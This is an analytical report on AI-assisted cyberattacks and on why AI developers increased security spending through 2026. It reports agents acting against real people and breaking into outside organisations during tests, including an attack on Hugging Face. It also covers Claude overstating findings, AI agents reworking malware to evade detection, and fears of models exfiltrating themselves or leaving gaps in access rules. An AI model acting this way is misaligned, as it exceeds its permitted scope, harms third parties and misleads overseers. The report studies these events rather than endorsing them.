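AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. But several conditions besides the routing mistake and the lack of human defenders made Zero Energy easier. AISI had to turn off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and the systems ran with software updates from before September 2026, Help Net Security reports. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. The results are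 therefore a minimum for the models' ability, but not for how often attacks on real companies would succeed.

Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

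A more realistic cyber range can also be more dangerous. During an AISI test, agents with internet access acted against real people outside their task. AISI reported this in August, paused its riskiest tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Tighter limits on internet access make such accidents less likely but also deny the model resources that a real attacker would have.

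### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

OpenAI grades its models' hacking ability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working attack code for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

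OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it restricted the model's strongest cyber functions to selected testers.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attack code for known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included information about those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. It also discovered two unknown flaws and used them in one of its attacks. In separate trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and gained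 full control of a well-protected operating system.

A test by the security company Irregular gave less clear-cut results. Irregular set Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices, and it solved 86 of them, or 38 per cent, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had no success against "fully hardened targets". Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". Together, their results suggest that Astra can break into many well-protected products but not yet the best-protected ones. This may still meet OpenAI's definition, which requires "many" systems, not all.

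Irregular also tested whether the models could avoid detection. This was the only skill in its tests on which the newer model, Astra, did little better than Sol, scoring 52 per cent to Sol's 51. The comparison is weak because the suite that included these exercises had only 22 challenges. The result still matters for espionage, because a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year needs stealth more than speed.

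### The campaign of 2025 and the dispute over it

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service, which it disclosed two months later. GTG-1002 was using Claude Code in a campaign against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, according to Fortune (2025). People picked the targets and approved the main decisions. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again* reports that AI carried out up to 80 to 90 per cent of the attack, which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said ran "literally with the click of a button".

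If the AI's share of the work takes none of the hackers' time, a team can run five times as many attacks as before when the AI does 80 per cent of the work, and ten times as many when it does 90 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because hackers have to check what the AI tells them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) acknowledges that Claude overstated some of its findings and claimed to have login details that did not work.

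Security researchers complained that they couldn't verify this account. Anthropic had not named the victims or published the usual technical traces, such as network addresses and samples of malicious code, which other companies could have looked for in their records. Some also doubted that the share of the work that was automated meant much, because hackers have long used ordinary programs to automate routine steps.

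Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Those organisations could check its account against their own records, but outside readers could not. The company has since repeated the main facts in its share-sale filing, according to NDTV Profit, and investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing. This makes it very unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaign. It doesn't confirm the judgement that the Chinese state was responsible, or the figure of 80 to 90 per cent, which depends on whether Anthropic was counting commands, tasks or hours.

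The critics were right about the missing evidence, but later cases have made the general claim more believable. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 that the Israeli security firm Dream investigated. Over four days, up to eight AI agents broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream sells security services, but Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed its central claim that AI agents had broken into government systems. The ministry did not say who had sent them.

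### Spying on Ukraine with Claude

The "Russian-aligned" campaign in Anthropic's September 2026 report is the most detailed public case of a state-linked group using AI. Most targets were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic reports that the hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the software for a drone's vision system, which they spent several days reverse-engineering. They also spied on travellers through hotel Wi-Fi and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

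Claude helped the hackers at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its most important contribution may have been to keep their tools from being detected. Security products recognise malicious software by features that analysts have seen before, so hackers have to rebuild a tool once defenders identify it. This group's AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its tools, then altered the tools until the products no longer detected them.

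If AI helps hackers rebuild a tool faster after defenders recognise it, they can use it more of the time, even if the tool itself is no better. In an invented example, a tool works for ten days before defenders recognise it and takes 20 days to rebuild, so the hackers can use it a third of the time. If AI shortens the rebuilding to one day, they can use it about 91 per cent of the time. Defenders would then have to recognise new versions much faster, or look for suspicious behaviour that stays the same whatever the tool looks like.

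Anthropic said its attribution was consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard. That is more cautious than saying that Russia's foreign intelligence service ordered the campaign. But outsiders can check more of this account than of the one from 2025, because Anthropic published technical traces and Microsoft had described the hotel Wi-Fi method in its own report in July.

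*Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) states that none of the intrusions in Anthropic's report relied on a new technique. The hackers used versions of Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which anybody could buy, rather than Anthropic's strongest models. The campaign is therefore weak evidence of what a state could do with Mythos, or with Astra if its safeguards were removed.

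Other companies have reported state-linked groups using AI to work on a larger scale. The ConnectWise hackers targeted more than 2,250 customers with the help of an AI tool, according to Microsoft. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their volume of attacks after using DeepSeek and other open-weight models for some of the preparation, Lee reports. Both figures are for attempts, and a group that doubles its attempts may gain much less than twice as many secrets, especially if it had already attacked its most promising targets.

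### Who gains most

A strong state gains mainly speed and scale from AI. It already has experts, and it automated some of their work long before AI agents existed. Lee points out that the Chinese contractor whose domains the FBI seized in August had been running its scanning platform since 2018. AI agents can extend this automation to jobs that once needed a person's judgement, such as reading stolen documents or adapting an attack to an unfamiliar network.

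AI also makes less capable groups more skilled. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates and was probably based in Changsha attacked about 50 organisations. According to Riley, the group's AI agents produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though any of these may turn out to be harmless. Russian-speaking criminals attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed.

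A less capable group can gain proportionally more from AI than a strong agency and still do much less harm. In another invented example, a strong agency runs 100 operations a year and succeeds in 30. AI lets it run 200 at the same success rate, so it succeeds in 60. A less capable group runs ten operations a year and succeeds in 2 per cent of them, or one every five years. AI raises its success rate to 20 per cent, or two successes a year. The group's successes have grown tenfold, but it has added fewer than two a year, while the agency has added 30. But if hundreds of such groups exist, their combined gain could easily exceed the agency's.

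Besides skill, a less capable state lacks the ability to coordinate an attack and the staff to use what it steals. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that high-risk users now stand out for their orchestration, the ability to organise AI agents into a complete attack. An intelligence agency also has translators, analysts who know which documents matter, and officers who can make use of them. A group without these people may steal a ministry's email but be unable to do much with it.

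There is much less evidence about less capable states than about criminals and major powers. Anthropic says hackers in more and more countries have adopted AI agents, but Russia, the subject of its most extensive case, already had some of the world's best hackers. A less capable state could use an open-weight model without appearing in any developer's records. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months in AISI's tests. AISI has since found smaller gaps, but warns that these cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

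### Defenders with the same models

A company can use these models to attack its own network before anyone else does. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, a weekly test on a network like Zero Energy would cost less than $9,000 a year in computing. Fixing the flaws it found would cost far more, because engineers have to change systems that people are using. OpenAI and Irregular are reporting the flaws that Astra found to the people who can fix them, but customers are protected only after they install the fixes.

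Defenders have some advantages when they use AI. They can give the model their own source code and network plans, which an outsider has to steal or guess, and they don't have to hide. But an attacker needs only one route that works, and doesn't care if its AI crashes the victim's computers while searching for one. A hospital can't let an agent experiment that freely on the systems that run its wards.

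IBM (2026) reports that companies using AI and automation for security cut the cost of a breach by almost $2 million on average. This is some evidence that defenders benefit, but IBM sells security products, and companies that buy such tools may also have better staff and newer systems. The AI-enabled attacks in IBM's study were mostly deepfake impersonation and malware. Having staff confirm unusual requests by phone helps a company defend against impersonation, whatever model the attacker has.

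### Working out who did it

Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a state was behind it, but Anthropic's investigators say this sign is no longer reliable. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose investigators initially think a state and a criminal gang are equally likely to be responsible. If states carry out sophisticated attacks nine times as often as gangs do, seeing one should raise the investigators' estimate that a state was responsible to 90 per cent. If AI helps gangs so much that states carry out such attacks only one and a half times as often, the estimate should rise to just 60 per cent.

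The hackers' choice of targets and what they did with the data still help to attribute an attack to a state, because few criminals would spend days studying a drone's vision system or reading the messages of former Ukrainian officials. These signs now matter more to attribution than the quality of the code.

AI can even make attribution easier if hackers use a model through its developer's service. Anthropic could see what GTG-1002 and the group spying on Ukraine asked Claude to do, which investigators can rarely learn from a victim's computers. Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no such record with a developer. Dream could not determine which model the agents in Taiwan had used. Lee adds that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their models, so hackers who want to avoid notice have a reason to prefer those models.

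Most of the detailed public cases involve Claude because Anthropic investigates misuse and publishes what it finds, so they do not show that state hackers prefer Claude. A careful agency would probably keep its most sensitive work off an American company's servers, so the public cases may also leave that work out.

### The breaches of October 2026

Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about a surge in attacks that some in the industry call "Black October". Most reported large increases, many between 30 and 100 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year.

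| Firm | Reported change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Incidents up 72 per cent | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60 per cent | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41 per cent, severe ones level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27 per cent | October 2025 |
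| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23 per cent | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents flat | October 2025 |

The increase is probably real, because firms in several countries noticed it and some had to turn away paying customers. Its size is much less certain. The firms counted different things and compared them with different periods. A customer Sygnia turned away may have called three other firms, each of which would have recorded a request for help. A firm that gained customers during the year would also have seen more incidents even if hackers had not attacked more often.

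The survey does not separate the effect of AI from other causes either. That month, hackers could exploit a serious new flaw in PHP, a widely used programming language, though researchers had used AI to find it. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 described a year-long rise in minor break-ins and was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders. His observation is consistent with AI helping less skilled attackers more than it helps the best ones, but it is one firm's experience.

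The survey also reveals very little about states. Many of the victims faced extortion or theft by criminals, who make themselves known when they ask for money. Spies try to avoid being noticed, so their activity could double in a month without changing the number of calls to Sygnia. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that hackers had used AI in an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to ITPro's *Security firms face doubling in incidents thanks to AI*, but the use of AI does not show that another government was responsible.

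For the first time, more breaches began with a software flaw (31 per cent) than with stolen credentials, according to Verizon's annual review of more than 31,000 incidents (Shepardson, *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says*). We would expect this if AI were making flaws easier to find and use, but better password protection could also have contributed.

### Two warnings about encryption

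In their joint statement of December 2026, the NSA and two other US government offices saw no immediate and widespread threat to encryption. The same day, the NSA issued its own advisory, which seemed to contradict the statement. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA said in the advisory that recent discoveries by AI companies, together with quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

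Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam thinks the statements are about different questions, according to ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*. The joint statement is about whether attackers can break encryption today. The advisory also covers adversaries, mainly intelligence agencies, who are storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later.

A simple rule, usually credited to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, shows how both can be true. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years needed to upgrade the encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some messages will become readable too soon. An embassy that needs 20 years of secrecy and takes five years to upgrade will have some messages exposed too soon if anyone can break its present encryption within 25 years. A shop whose payment codes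 expire within minutes is at risk only if someone can break its encryption before it finishes upgrading.

AI may shorten *z*, but the public can't tell by how much. Anthropic had announced a few days earlier that unreleased Claude models had helped find a faster way to attack the mathematics behind two of the new encryption standards. The method needs a quantum computer and far too many resources to be practical, and the cryptographers who reviewed it still recommended adopting the standards, according to UA.News' *Anthropic reports theoretical weaknesses in two US crypto standards*. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery but would not say which companies had made it, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

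That secrecy is reasonable while people still depend on the weakened systems. A state that stole the method could use it without a good model of its own, and the states with the largest stores of intercepted messages would gain the most.

Upgrading is slow, so the NSA wants operators of military and intelligence networks to speed up now. US and British officials want large organisations to finish by the start of 2031, according to Arab News. An upgrade can protect only messages sent afterwards, because copies already made keep their old protection.

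### Measuring the difference AI makes

AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker, which is the measurement most needed to estimate how much AI adds to a state's attack. An evaluator could randomly assign teams to attack a realistic network with or without a frontier model while a security team tries to stop them. Beginners and experts should be tested in separate trials to show which group gains more from AI.

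Such a trial would have to be fairly large. If 30 per cent of teams succeeded without AI and 60 per cent with it, the evaluator would need about 42 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. It may be hard to find 84 teams of real experts. Fewer would be needed if every team attacked two similar networks, one with the model and one without. The evaluator should also record how long each team went unnoticed, because a model that doubled the rate of successful break-ins would be of little use for espionage if it also got every intruder caught within an hour.

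Better incident data would show whether results like these carry over to real attacks. Security firms could agree on what counts as an incident, remove duplicates, and report incidents per thousand customers. They could also record whether they found evidence of AI use or only inferred it from the attackers' speed. If investigators label every fast attack as AI-enabled, a rise in reported AI-enabled attacks is weak evidence that attackers are using AI more.

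Developers could help by publishing the exact number of targets and successes for each state-linked campaign they discover. Anthropic said that GTG-1002 succeeded against a small number of its roughly 30 targets, but the method would look much more effective with six successes than with two. The exact number would also need to be compared with what the same hackers achieved before they had AI. Western intelligence agencies probably have years of such records for a group as old as Midnight Blizzard, and they could publish the change in its success rate without naming victims.

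## What led the developers to spend more on security

In May 2025 Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it adopted its strictest protection yet for model weights. It wanted to keep criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most disloyal employees from stealing them, but its standard did not cover states that specifically target the company. The new controls included a slower outgoing connection from the systems that hold the weights and a rule that a second person must approve certain kinds of access.

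By Anthropic's own account, one of the best-known security projects at any developer was not mainly a response to state hackers. Constantin describes more recent hires and locked offices as defences against state espionage. The threat of state espionage explains some of the developers' measures much better than others.

### What each company did, and when

| Date | Measure | Reason the company gave | Earlier event that might explain it |
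|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, to its board | His experience in cybersecurity | The indictment of a Google engineer in March |
| October 2024 | Anthropic planned office sweeps for hidden devices, an in-house security team and an executive risk council | More capable models need more security | The same indictment; phishing of OpenAI's staff |
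| February 2025 | Google DeepMind recommended security levels for models with dangerous abilities | Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards | DeepSeek's release of R1 in January |
| May 2025 | Anthropic tightened its protection of weights | The model might help someone make weapons | Its own tests of Claude Opus 4 |
| By July 2025 | OpenAI divided sensitive projects into compartments | General investment in security | The release of R1, after which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying |
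| August 2025 | OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran, to run corporate security | In 2026 it spoke of protecting its "technology, data and people" | The release of R1 |
| August 2025 | Anthropic set up a national security advisory council | Advice on how governments use AI | A Pentagon contract in July |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy named SL4 as a goal for the industry | Security should rise with a model's abilities | The Chinese hacking campaign that used Claude Code |
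| August 2026 | OpenAI stopped work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, and paused some training | Astra might reach the Critical level | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| August 2026 | Anthropic paused some tests and training, and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work | Better alignment and security | Its models' break-ins at three organisations |
| By October 2026 | Anthropic delayed a training run by more than a month | Preventing the theft of weights and intellectual property | Alibaba's copying of Claude; the break-ins |
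| Reported in November 2026 | OpenAI had hired from the CIA, Anthropic had hired intelligence staff to watch for internal risks, and Meta had closed a building to most employees | OpenAI called security a matter of "national importance" | The recorder at OpenAI, though some measures may be older |

The last column lists possible causes. A company may have decided on a measure long before announcing it, and may have had reasons it would rather not publish.

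### What the dates rule out

The espionage cases of 2026 came too late to explain the security measures developers took in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic, for example, planned its sweeps for hidden devices almost two years before OpenAI found a recorder behind a television.

The press has confused the order of events before. In March 2025, NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* presented the sweeps as new. Anthropic's security programme also included several clearance levels for staff, separate permissions for each role, and training about insider threats. A corrected version, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, explains that the sweeps, the security team and the risk council came from Anthropic's October 2024 policy. DeepSeek didn't release R1 until January 2025, so it can't have caused them.

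In March 2025, Anthropic added a rule about when it would tighten security. One trigger was a model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons. The state in that rule is a possible user of the model, whether it bought access or stole a copy, so the rule is not evidence that a state had attacked Anthropic.

The timing of a security measure can't rule out that a company adopted it because of a threat it only expected. Anthropic, for example, could have read about the Google engineer Linwei Ding and the theft from OpenAI's staff forum and decided that it might be the next target. The design of a measure gives some evidence of which threat the company had in mind, because each kind of attacker calls for somewhat different defences.

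### Measures that fit a foreign state

A developer's mention of SL4 is the clearest sign that it is concerned about attacks by states, because SL4, unlike SL3, is meant to stop an intelligence agency. However, Anthropic mentioned SL4 as a recommendation for the industry, and the December 2026 reviews rated both Anthropic and OpenAI below that level, according to EconoTimes. The defences the two companies have finished building are therefore mostly ones a developer would want even if no state were interested in it.

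Anthropic's sweeps for hidden microphones are also consistent with a concern about state spying, though a private investigator working for a rival could plant microphones too. Anthropic uses advanced detection equipment in the sweeps to look for "intruders", which suggests that it expected someone better equipped than a curious employee.

Large companies have long hired retired FBI agents to deal with theft, leaks and threats to executives, so OpenAI's hiring of Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, doesn't by itself show that the company feared foreign spies. His job covers corporate security in general. A developer that feared only competitors would have less need for former intelligence officers, who know how foreign services recruit and pressure people. Hiring several people from the CIA would therefore be stronger evidence, particularly if their work concerned foreign recruitment,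 but OpenAI hasn't published their duties.

Anthropic's "internal risk" staff watch the company's own employees. An employee who copies files may be working for a state, a rival or himself, and even a full trial did not settle which was true of Ding. A company can try to prevent such copying without knowing who the employee is working for.

Anthropic's advisory council is weak evidence of any of this, because the company set it up mainly to advise on how the United States and its allies could use AI for national security. That purpose is closer to selling the product than to guarding it, though the council looks like a defence against spies because its members include Roy Blunt, a former senator, and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

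The case that state attacks changed security practices is stronger for the platform operators. Google rebuilt its internal network and login systems after Chinese hackers broke in, and Microsoft applied current standards to its old systems after two state intrusions. As part of Google, Google DeepMind is partly protected by changes Google made in response to an attack that took place before it bought DeepMind.

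DeepMind's reasons for its February 2025 security levels apply to any thief, state-sponsored or not. The levels cover models that could, for example, help with a serious cyberattack or automate AI research. DeepMind's main argument was that a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model. It added that one developer's security would be much less useful if others did not match it, since an attacker could steal a similar model elsewhere.

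### Keeping secrets from rivals

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up a security clampdown after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI already had a system called "tenting", in which only employees cleared for a project could discuss it. The company later added fingerprint checks for some rooms and kept some of its technology on computers with no outside connection.

Compartments protect unpublished methods, but none of these measures would have stopped DeepSeek from copying answers through accounts, as OpenAI accused it of doing. OpenAI most likely adopted them because R1 showed how quickly a rival could catch up, which made every secret OpenAI still had more valuable. DeepSeek is a private company, so fearing it is different from fearing the Chinese government, even if the government would learn whatever DeepSeek learned.

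Commercial secrecy explains Meta's closed building at least as well as fear of state spying does. The building houses the company's Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. If one employee in 10,000 would pass on a secret (an invented rate), a lab open to 70,000 people would admit about seven who would do so, while a lab open to 300 would have a 3 per cent chance of admitting even one. The calculation is the same whether the secret goes to Beijing, a competitor or a journalist, so the closed building is weak evidence of whom Meta fears most.

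DeepMind also introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that it considered strategic, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. The delay does little against a state that can read DeepMind's email, but it gives the company time to put an idea into a product before its competitors do.

American trade secret law gives developers another reason to spend on security. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that let any employee read its training methods would find it harder to sue an employee who took them to a competitor, or anyone else who stole them.

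### The pauses of August 2026

The developers' own agents best explain what happened in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This was 18 days after OpenAI had traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the part of its reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. These delays made sense if the danger was an agent that learned to break out of its test, and they gave engineers time to improve the test environments. They would have made less sense as a response to a foreign spy, who could steal the existing weights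 during the pause.

Astra's hacking ability was a second reason, and it is hard to separate from the first. OpenAI's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards as soon as a model may be at the Critical level, even before release. OpenAI would probably have tightened its controls on Astra that summer even without the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have been less likely to pause other training as well.

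Similarly, Anthropic suspended some of its pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning after its models broke into other organisations, NDTV reports. An error had left a partner's test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions said to disable web access. A prudent developer would fix such an error even if there were no threat from states.

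Anthropic expects its reliance on its own models to create further security risks. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic warns that misbehaving models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such a vulnerability would be just as useful to a spy as any other, so this risk is also a reason to worry more about states.

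Anthropic delayed the training run for a different reason, the risk of theft. The run was for a new base model, the large general model from which Anthropic makes its products. CBS News reports that the filing lists states and insiders among the threats to the company's data, but the published passages on the delay don't specify whom Anthropic was worried about. A new model is most valuable before release, when rivals and spies can't yet buy access to it.

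The delay of more than a month mentioned in the filing of 26 October may be the same as the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November. The roughly 150 engineers from August may also overlap with the "well over 100 people" whom the company was moving in November. Anthropic has not given dates for the delays or named the teams, so adding these figures together could count the same delay and some of the same staff twice.

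### What the law requires

None of the three main sets of rules for frontier developers requires protection against the most capable states.

| Rules | Security duty | Reporting | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan that covers how the developer protects unreleased weights from tampering or theft by insiders or outsiders | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, including theft of weights that causes death or injury | January 2026 |
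| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as California's | Safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Set a security goal that covers at least non-state attackers and insiders, and take measures to meet it | Serious security breaches, including copied weights, within five days | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

California's law applies in full to companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. They must describe their security and then do what they described, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a developer that promised only modest security and delivered it would comply.

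The EU code is more specific. Signatories agree to encrypt stored model weights, run background checks on people who could access the weights, and have their security reviewed. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act requires adequate protection of the most powerful models and the buildings and machines that hold them, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in another way that it complies.

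These rules explain little of what developers did before August 2025. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 and its weight protections of May 2025 came before any of the rules applied, though the EU had already passed its act and companies could prepare for it. Developers may also have influenced the rules. SB 53 legally required safety plans of the kind that leading developers were already publishing, which helps prevent a developer from quietly dropping its plan when money is short.

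Legal requirements could become a bigger reason for security spending in future. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that Congress require developers to have a security programme covering the whole development environment, including training machines and the access given to trusted partners. Developers would regularly test their defences against both hackers and insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they had found and whether they had fixed them. Anthropic gave "sophisticated state actors" as a reason for the proposal. The required protection would increase with the harm a theft could do, and the proposal sets no specific security level. The rules would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 calculations for a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

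Such a law would also remove the disadvantage of spending on security before competitors do, which is a good reason for a company to want it even if it has no interest in hurting those competitors.

Regulators can apply pressure without a new law. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic about consumer protection, privacy, and the safety and security of its products. The demand came after the August measures, so it can't have caused them, although the Commission's inquiry into the industry had been under way for some weeks before it became public.

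### Customers, shareholders and insurers

Customers influence developers' security more than laws do, because they can leave quickly. Around 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use, according to The Indian Express. Most of them could move their work to another model within weeks of a serious breach. Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not anyone uses it, including at least $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon over several years. With these fixed costs, it can't afford to lose its customers' trust for even a few months.

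That explains spending on the privacy of conversations better than spending on protecting the weights. A bank that uses Claude wants to know that nobody else can read its documents, but it has little reason to care whether a foreign government can run a copy of the model. Privacy and reliability, which business customers ask for, were two of the three jobs Anthropic moved its engineers to in August.

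Every measure in the table came before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. But the company had been preparing for the sale since at least the summer, and a breach just before it could have been ruinous. Listing in the United States also requires a company to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, although the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. Anthropic would have to decide whether a theft of model weights was serious enough, but it would be hard to argue that the theft of its main product didn't matter to investors.

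Shareholders had limited influence over the training delay, even though it could reduce revenue and let competitors get ahead. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' interests against those of other people the company affects and against its public purpose, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The founders also keep 50.1 per cent of the votes. An investor who thought the delay too long could do little except sell the shares. Many investors might have approved anyway, because a stolen model would be worth much less to them than one released a month late.

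Insurance would normally spread some of this risk, but Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company without insurance has a stronger motive to prevent losses it would bear itself. It has no such motive to prevent losses that would bankrupt it before it could pay for them, and a foreign state's use of a stolen model in a war would probably cause losses that large.

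### What the developers spend

No leading developer is known to publish a security budget. Press accounts of Anthropic's filing give detailed figures for computing but none for security.

In 2025 Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The other $5.32 billion covered everything else, including salaries, offices, sales and security. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so its costs were about $17 billion. It spent $8.95 billion of this on computing, leaving about $8 billion. That remainder must include security spending, except for any computing that the security staff use, but it is far too large to be a useful estimate of that spending.

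Staff numbers are the next best guide. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, says that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. The 150 engineers were about 3 per cent of them. If each costs the company $1 million a year, an invented but not unreasonable figure, together they cost $150 million a year, or less than half of 1 per cent of its costs at the rate of early 2026. The loss of their previous work may matter more than their pay.

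The cost of the delayed training run is harder to estimate. Anthropic spent about $1.5 billion a month on computing in early 2026, which is a rough upper limit on the value of the machine time that a month's delay could have wasted. The actual waste was probably much lower, since the company could have used the same chips to serve customers or run experiments. It would still have lost a month of sales from a better model, which nobody can calculate without knowing how good the model will be.

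The cost of acting against customers who break the rules is clearer. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers whom it later found to be violating its policies or commercial terms. Not all of them were copying the model, and some would have stayed as honest customers if Anthropic had stopped them earlier. Even so, closing accounts can cost a developer more than a large security team.

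A shortage of experienced engineers and of time before the next release holds Anthropic back much more than a lack of money. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, enough in principle for one of the secure data centres that Nevo wants the government to build. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total more than twice that sum, so much of the money is already committed. Even so, Anthropic could find another $1 billion a year for security if it chose to.

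### What safety research gains and loses

Many of the controls that protect a model from theft also guard against harm by the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists internal monitoring and security controls among its main protections against sabotage by the company's own models. The dangers it considers include a model copying itself out of the company and then operating on its own.

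This arrangement is awkwardly circular because, according to the same report, Anthropic uses Claude widely for its own security work, in some cases without a human operator. A model that helps write the access rules could easily leave a gap in them. Security staff who check the model's work are therefore doing practical safety research, and some of the engineers who moved in August may be contributing more to safety than they did before.

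Whether moving engineers to security slows safety research depends on what they were working on before. Moving an engineer off a shopping feature doesn't slow it, but moving one who was building tools to detect deceptive models could set that research back by months, because few people have the skills to do it. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how many of the 150 people it moved came from each part of the company.

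Secrecy does more lasting damage, because safety researchers can't test a training method they don't know exists. DeepMind's embargo can delay work that outsiders would want to check. A developer could reduce the harm by clearing some of its safety researchers for every compartment, but each would then be an especially attractive target for recruitment.

Outside evaluators may lose access as well. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that neither company would give the UK's AI Security Institute its new models to test. Anthropic had now declined twice in a month. Security is one possible reason, since a model could leak from any organisation with early access, but commercial or political reasons are just as plausible. The institute had tested a new version of Astra by December, so the break was short at least for OpenAI.

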